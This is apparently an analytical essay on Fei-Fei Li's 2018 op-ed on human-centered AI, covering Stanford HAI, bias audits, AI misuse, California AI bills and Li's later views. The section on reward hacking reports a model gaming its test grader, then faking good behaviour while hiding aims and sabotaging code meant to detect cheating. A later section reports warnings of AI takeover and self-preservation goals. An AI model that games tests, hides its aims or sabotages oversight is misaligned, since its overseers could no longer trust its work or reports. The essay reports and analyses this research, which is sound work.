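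The institute did less well on the other complaint Li had made in the driveway. Quartz, a business news site, reported in the week of the launch that more than 100 of the 121 faculty members first listed appeared to be white. It was fair to judge the founders on this because they had named the lack of underrepresented groups as a reason for creating the institute, although they could only draw on professors Stanford had already hired, and that faculty was not very diverse. The founders had also funded a longer-term remedy. In *Opening the Gate*, they announced research internships for graduates of AI4All, the nonprofit that grew out of Li's summer program for high school girls.

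### A review before the money

The institute's most concrete version of the third goal is the Ethics and Society Review, which makes researchers consider social harm before they receive a grant. Michael Bernstein, Margaret Levi and colleagues described it in *Ethics and Society Review* (2021). American universities already review experiments on people, but those reviews protect the participants. A researcher could use photographs already online to build a program that picks out protesters in a crowd, and face few questions about what a government might do with it.

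Under the new procedure, applicants submit a statement with their research proposal. In the statement, they describe the risks the project poses to society as a whole, to particular groups and to other parts of the world, and commit to steps that would reduce them. A panel of faculty from several fields reads the statement. If the panel finds a risk the applicants missed or a remedy that seems too weak, it sends comments and the applicants revise their plan. The grant program releases the money only after the applicants complete this process.

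Bernstein and colleagues evaluated the review's first year, when they worked with a large AI grant program at Stanford. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in planning the research, possible misuse, and who was represented in the data. All the researchers surveyed were willing to go through the review again, and 58 percent said it had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 77 percent.

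These figures are based on what researchers said about a process that controls their funding, and they do not show that any project did less harm. The review also happens only once, before funding, and a project can change a great deal afterward, whereas Li wanted concern for A.I.'s effect on people to guide every step. But applicants cannot skip the review, and it lets people outside the project object while the plan is still easy to change. The Maven emails show no comparable review. Google's staff could object only after the company had signed the contract, and most of them learned of it from the press.

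Stanford has continued to fund the institute's approach, awarding $3.5 million in grants in November 2026 to seven interdisciplinary teams working on medicine, science, law and education. Earlier that year, in May, the university decided to merge the institute with Stanford Data Science under the HAI name, with Landay in charge. Stanford HAI said the merger reflects university leaders' belief that a human-centered focus is critical to the future of technology. Li became co-chair of the merged institute's advisory council and the university's special advisor on AI.

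### Li at AMD

In their 2018 announcement for Stanford HAI, Li and Etchemendy presented the university as the right home for human-centered AI because it could explore "uncertain new terrain with no promise of a commercial product". Li has since moved her own research into business, co-founding World Labs in 2024 to build world models, programs that learn from video and similar data how objects look and move in three dimensions. The company raised about $1 billion before AMD bought it in the fall of 2026.

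Li's reasons for selling World Labs were mainly technical, according to Oreskovic's *AMD acquires Fei-Fei Li’s physical AI startup World Labs for $8.2 billion* (2026). The two companies had worked together since 2025 to run World Labs' models efficiently on AMD's chips. Li wrote that without hardware designed for the purpose, AI "remains trapped in the digital world". The deal closed on November 16. According to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026), her team will continue its research and also advise AMD's engineers, so that new kinds of models can influence the design of the company's future chips. Li is now an executive vice president and AMD's chief scientist, and reports to its chief executive, Lisa Su.

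A job in industry does not contradict the op-ed. Li wrote it while working at Google, and she asked companies to behave responsibly, not scientists to avoid them. The job puts her in a position to act on her own request. Neither Oreskovic nor Evertiq reported any ethical commitment as part of the deal, though it is too early to judge what she will do with the post.

Li's public position on military AI has softened. *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles* (Gioino, 2026) describes a podcast interview in which the writer Walter Isaacson asked her which was more dangerous, the military use of AI or technologists' refusal to help with national security. Li declined to choose and called it "a very, very thorny issue". She said that people had always fought with the tools they had, from stones to airplanes, and that it was "hardly pragmatic and realistic" to expect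 AI to be an exception. In her view, AI is sometimes needed to defend peace, but people must sometimes control it so that it does not hurt others unnecessarily.

Gioino calls this a shift, but the two statements don't contradict each other, because in 2018 Li spoke about what she would work on herself and in 2026 about what armies will do. Still, Isaacson had given her an opening to repeat her refusal to work on weapons, and she did not take it in the remarks that Gioino reported. Her answer also gives little help to a company deciding which contracts to accept, as Google was in 2017.

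### What became of the phrase

Journalists soon associated "human-centered AI" with Li. Her statement about Maven put the phrase back in the news less than three months after the op-ed, and by the time the institute opened, one technology site was crediting her with inventing it. The term spread too widely among researchers to be the work of one author. In *We're Only Human After All* (2024), the philosopher of technology Mark Ryan counted more than 1,600 academic texts that used it and 27 universities with laboratories devoted to it. He also found it in use at Microsoft, IBM, Google, the European Union, the G7, the United Nations and the World Bank.

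Ryan thinks that this popularity hides some bad assumptions. One is that humans are not yet at the center of AI and must be put there. Like Guest, he argues that they are there already, though he draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault. In Project Maven, for example, sales staff, generals, engineers and analysts shaped the software at every stage, and it served a human purpose, but the people in the drone footage had no say. Asking for AI to be human-centered does not settle which humans it should serve when their interests conflict.

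Researchers who kept the term have mostly defined it more specifically. In *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems*, Xu, Dainoff and colleagues (2021) drew on about 890 papers to identify design problems that AI creates and ordinary software does not. Ordinary automation follows fixed rules. An airplane's autopilot, for example, does what its designers specified, and the pilot takes over in conditions those rules don't cover. A system that learns can behave in ways its makers did not foresee, and a user may not know when to step in. Xu and colleagues conclude that a human must remain "the ultimate decision maker". Testers can check whether a product meets that requirement by seeing if its user can overrule it, but they can't test a developer's concern this way.

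Xu and colleagues cite the Times op-ed, as "Li, 2018," for the claim that AI is hard to control because its development is decentralized and the barriers to entry are low. That is not quite what Li wrote in the op-ed, but the claim appears in nearly the same words in the announcement she and Etchemendy wrote for Stanford seven months later. Xu and colleagues also cite the op-ed for the founding of the Stanford institute, which Stanford had not yet announced when the Times published the piece. Their reference list includes the October announcement separately, so they probably mixed up the two.

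The error is small and may not be common, but it affects measures of the op-ed's influence, since a count of papers that cite "Li, 2018" would include some whose ideas came from the institute. It also changes what readers will think Li said. Xu and colleagues keep the warning about decentralization but omit the more hopeful point that follows it in the October text, that although nobody can control something so diffuse, "there is much we can do to guide it responsibly".

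## How the op-ed framed AI risk

Li names four dangers in the op-ed: lost jobs, bias against underrepresented groups, the erosion of privacy and a "global intelligence race". In each, people cause harm by building or using AI, or are harmed as it spreads, for example when an employer cuts staff or a company collects data it has no right to. She does not mention weapons, deliberate misuse, loss of human control or extinction.

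A thousand-word op-ed has to leave things out, so the omissions are weak evidence of what Li believed. They still matter because she offers her three goals as a guide to developing AI responsibly. A developer's concern for people does little to stop a user who means harm, and it helps with a system's unintended behavior only if the developer can notice that behavior.

### Evidence on bias

Li gives no evidence of bias, but strong evidence had appeared a month earlier. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, a former doctoral student of Li's, tested programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They collected portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by gender and skin tone.

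Microsoft's program misclassified 6.3 percent of all the faces, including 20.8 percent of darker-skinned women but no lighter-skinned men. IBM's program had the widest gap, with error rates of 0.3 percent for lighter-skinned men and 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women. Developers could easily have missed these gaps because lighter-skinned people made up about 80 and 86 percent of two collections of faces that researchers commonly used for testing, so a program could score well on average and still misclassify many darker-skinned women.

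In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on newer versions of the programs. Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5 percent and IBM's to 17 percent. The rate for Amazon's program, which the first study had not covered, was 31 percent. Li was therefore right about bias, but the companies seem to have improved most where outsiders had measured and published their failures. In her third goal, she calls for concern but does not mention measurement.

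Li later organized a workshop on facial recognition with two Stanford colleagues, when Clearview AI was in the news for its face-search software. According to Stanford HAI, they discussed how to reduce bias and how policymakers could regulate the technology. The op-ed had not asked policymakers to regulate it.

### Deliberate misuse

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018, covered much of what Li left out. Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 26 researchers from universities, OpenAI and other organizations, examined what criminals, terrorists and governments could do with AI within about five years. Their examples included phishing messages tailored to each victim, swarms of armed drones and fabricated videos of politicians. Much of their argument was that AI would reduce the labor needed for an attack. Criminals send few convincing fraudulent messages because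 each one takes time to research and write, and software that did this work would let them target many more people.

Li's list of dangers hardly overlaps with that of Brundage and colleagues. They deliberately excluded mass unemployment and noted that unintended harms such as bias had already received more attention. They wanted researchers to consider misuse when deciding what to study and publish, while Li asked researchers to work with other disciplines so that machines would understand people better. She had reason to think about at least one of the group's subjects, because Google was analyzing drone footage for Project Maven.

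Li now talks openly about misuse. 虎嗅网's *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026) is an edited Chinese text of her interview with the historian Stephen Kotkin. In it, she says the same technology can simulate a street for training a self-driving car or produce a deepfake, a fabricated recording of a real person. She admits that methods her generation of researchers built are damaging society's ability to establish the truth. She still wants engineers to work with lawyers, ethicists, social scientists and policymakers, but now she wants them to work on preventing abuse.

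### "Machine values are human values"

At the end of the op-ed, Li cites a saying that there are no machine values, only human ones. She has credited it to the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who advised Google's cloud AI business on ethics, according to the Carnegie Council (2022). Li was still making this point in 2024, when Frueh asked her in the interview *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values* what it means to develop AI in a human-centered way. She answered that AI is a tool, and that tools "don't have independent values".

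The saying can mean that people are responsible for what their machines do, or that machines have no aims except those people gave them. The first can be true without the second. For example, a dog's owner is responsible when it bites a neighbor, even though the owner never gave the dog the aim of biting anyone.

Li's own ImageNet shows how values can enter a system without anyone choosing them. Its categories came from WordNet, and 2,832 of them were for kinds of people. In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2020), Yang, Qinami, Li and colleagues judged 1,593 of these to be offensive or too sensitive to use. The slurs among them were human values in the sense that people had invented them, but Li's team had not meant to teach them to a machine. Vallor describes something similar in her inaugural lecture at Edinburgh, where she compares AI to a mirror.

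The alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, goes further. Developers rarely write down a modern system's aims. They choose a score, and training strengthens whatever behavior raises it. Clark and Amodei of OpenAI gave an example in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course, assuming this would lead it to finish the race. Instead, it drove in circles in a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, and it crashed and caught fire along the way. It never finished the race but scored about 20 percent more than human players.

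The boat example does not affect the claim about responsibility, since people chose the score and ran the training. If anything, they are more responsible because they knew the method could go wrong. But the example does weaken the claim about aims, since nobody wanted a boat that circles a lagoon. Li's defenders could reply that the program did pursue a human aim, badly expressed. That reply works for the boat, because the mistake is visible in the scoring rule, but it works less well when a system does things that its scoring rule never rewarded.

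### A model that learned to cheat

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic produced such a case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They further trained a language model on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. Then they gave it programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed cheating, and rewarded it whenever its program passed the tests. One way to cheat was to end the testing program early with a signal that the grader counted as success.

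The model learned to cheat, as the team expected. At about the same point in training, its behavior also became worse on tasks that had nothing to do with passing tests. When the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, in half of its answers it reasoned about how to appear well-behaved while hiding other aims. When they asked it to help write software for detecting cheating, it sabotaged the work in 12 percent of attempts, although training had never rewarded it for sabotage or for hiding its aims.

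The team reduced the model's wider misbehavior by 75 to 90 percent by telling it during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, though it still cheated. A plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that cheats tend to be untrustworthy in other ways too. If so, its bad aims came from humans. But then "human values" includes every motive anyone has ever written about, and a developer can no longer use the saying to predict what a particular machine will do.

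The experiment was partly artificial, because the researchers supplied the documents about cheating and chose tasks that allowed it. It shows that training can produce aims nobody intended, but not how often this happens in models that companies release.

Li doubts that current models have human-like awareness, since mathematics explains what they do. She told Dawn Nakagawa of the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, that awareness also depends on having a body, which an algorithm lacks, according to 凤凰网's edited transcript of their podcast interview. Even if she is right, the alignment problem does not require awareness. The boat program, for example, drove in circles even though mathematics completely explained its behavior.

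### Present harms and takeover

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks this kind of failure could end in disaster. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they learn to game the grading. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, had warned in May of machines with their own "preservation goals", according to *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A system can acquire such a goal without fearing death, because being switched off would stop it from finishing almost any task.

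The best reply on Li's behalf is that people can measure and fix present harms. Buolamwini and Gebru found an error rate, the companies changed their products, and a second test confirmed the improvement. Nobody can test a forecast of takeover this way until it is too late. Attention to the distant danger may also benefit the companies that cause present harms. Gebru now argues that the real existential risk is the people who run AI companies. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) reports her view that existing laws should hold these companies liable, and that their approach to new rules is "a ploy for regulatory capture". The computer scientist Cal Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if the companies continue as they are, and thinks that harm is avoidable.

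This is a good argument for working on present harms, but it does not show that Christiano is wrong. A danger can be real and hard to measure, and three years is a short time to wait for better evidence. The two kinds of harm can also have the same cause. A model that fakes a passing test today gives a programmer broken software, and Christiano worries about the same training fault in more capable systems.

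It is also not clear that talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them but no less worried about bias or misinformation. The result is weaker evidence about parliaments, because legislators have limited time to divide among issues.

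### The California bill Li opposed

By 2024 Li was asking governments for more than the computer science education she had requested in the op-ed. She told Frueh that some policies should look into AI's harms in areas such as health care and finance, though "by policy I don't mean regulation exclusively". She especially wanted a national resource that would give universities computing power and data, partly because the public needs someone to trust when it cannot judge a product itself. Most people don't know how ibuprofen works, she said, but they take it because public and private studies have evaluated it.

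In 2024, California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It dealt with "critical harms" from AI, such as a biological weapon attack that killed many people or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million in damage. The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, about the scale of the next generation of leading models. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, test it before release, hold it back if the risk was unreasonable, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules.

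Li argued against the bill in Fortune in August 2024. She said it would punish a model's original developer for what others did with it, which no developer can fully predict. She thought the shutdown rule would discourage companies from releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, because programmers would not want to build on a model that could be shut down. Universities depend on open models because they cannot afford to train their own. She added that the bill would do nothing about bias or deepfakes, and that its threshold was arbitrary.

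Wiener answered that the shutdown rule applied only to copies under the developer's control, so a university could keep using a model it had downloaded. The $100 million threshold also excluded almost every academic project. Li was right about SB 1047 on bias and deepfakes, but California passed other bills on deepfakes in the same session. Her best point was about open models. A company that releases one cannot stop others from removing its safeguards, so a cautious lawyer might advise against releasing it, even without a shutdown rule.

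Some of the bill's supporters also pointed to Li's interests. She was running World Labs, which had raised $230 million by that October (Fortune, 2024). One of its main investors was Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill. The conflict was relevant to readers of her article, but it does not refute her arguments. World Labs was too small for the bill to cover, and Li had been campaigning for university research long before she founded it.

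Li's opposition to SB 1047 is harder to reconcile with the op-ed. She had written that AI's impact "will always be our responsibility" and that concern for people should guide development "at each step". SB 1047 would have given part of that responsibility to particular companies and required them to act before training, before release and every year after that. Li could accept the principle and still think the bill assigned the blame badly. But for six years she had left open who should bear that responsibility, and she rejected the legislature's proposed answer.

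Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size, when a small model used for an important decision might be more dangerous than a large one used for a trivial task. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and announced that Li would help develop a better approach.

### The California report and SB 53

Li led that work with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Its main proposal was that developers should disclose how they obtain their data, how they test their models, what they do about safety and security, and what effects the models have once people use them. Since companies might not judge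 themselves honestly, the group also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. This resembles Li's ibuprofen example, in which trust comes from evaluation by more than one party.

The group treated severe risks far more seriously than the op-ed had. It warned that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm. It found that, even since its draft in March, evidence had grown that AI could help novices make biological and other weapons and that people could lose control of AI. The group did not claim to know how likely the worst outcomes were. It argued that lawmakers should prepare for some harms before seeing them, just as people don't need to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would be destructive.

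Wiener drew on the report for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It has been in force since January 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | The California report | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write one and publish an edited copy | Disclose safety practices | Publish one and follow it |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Encourage independent evaluation | Disclose any use of outside evaluators |
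| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Create a reporting system | Report within 15 days |
| Whistleblowers | Protection | Protection | Protection |
| Dangerous models | Keep a means of shutdown, and hold back models with unreasonable risk | No such proposal | No such rule |

SB 53 follows the report Li led in relying mostly on disclosure, and its strictest rules apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It is weaker than the report on outside evaluation, which companies may skip if they say so. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control and thereby contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. Li's op-ed had left out this danger, but the report had supported taking it seriously.

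### Li on extinction in 2025 and 2026

Li's own statements give a fuller picture of her opinions than the group's report alone. In February 2025, a month before the draft, she wrote in the Financial Times that AI policy should follow science and not science fiction. In May she said in an interview (PBS, 2025) that every technology is "a double-edged sword", giving fire as an example. She had earlier compared AI with steam and electricity. Fire, steam and electricity can all kill people, but none can learn to game a test, so the comparisons leave out what worries Christiano.

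Extinction became a popular subject in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) describes an online panic as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely put the risk of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, or higher. Li had already given her opinion in an August interview with Bloomberg. According to *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕* (小小, 2026), she criticized Silicon Valley's extreme stories about human extinction and artificial general intelligence ruling over people for distracting from real policy work. She thought anyone who claims to know better than everyone else what is best for humanity is dangerous. She also partly blamed researchers, including herself, for communicating badly with a frightened public.

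Li's list of dangers has grown since 2018. It now includes deepfakes and disinformation, and she expects armies to use AI, as Gioino reported. She has also come to support a larger role for government. But when she feels discouraged about the future, she told Frueh, it is "because of people, not because of this technology". The op-ed also traced the danger to people, and her remarks in 2026 suggest that she still holds this view, even though the report she led for California described loss of control as a serious concern.
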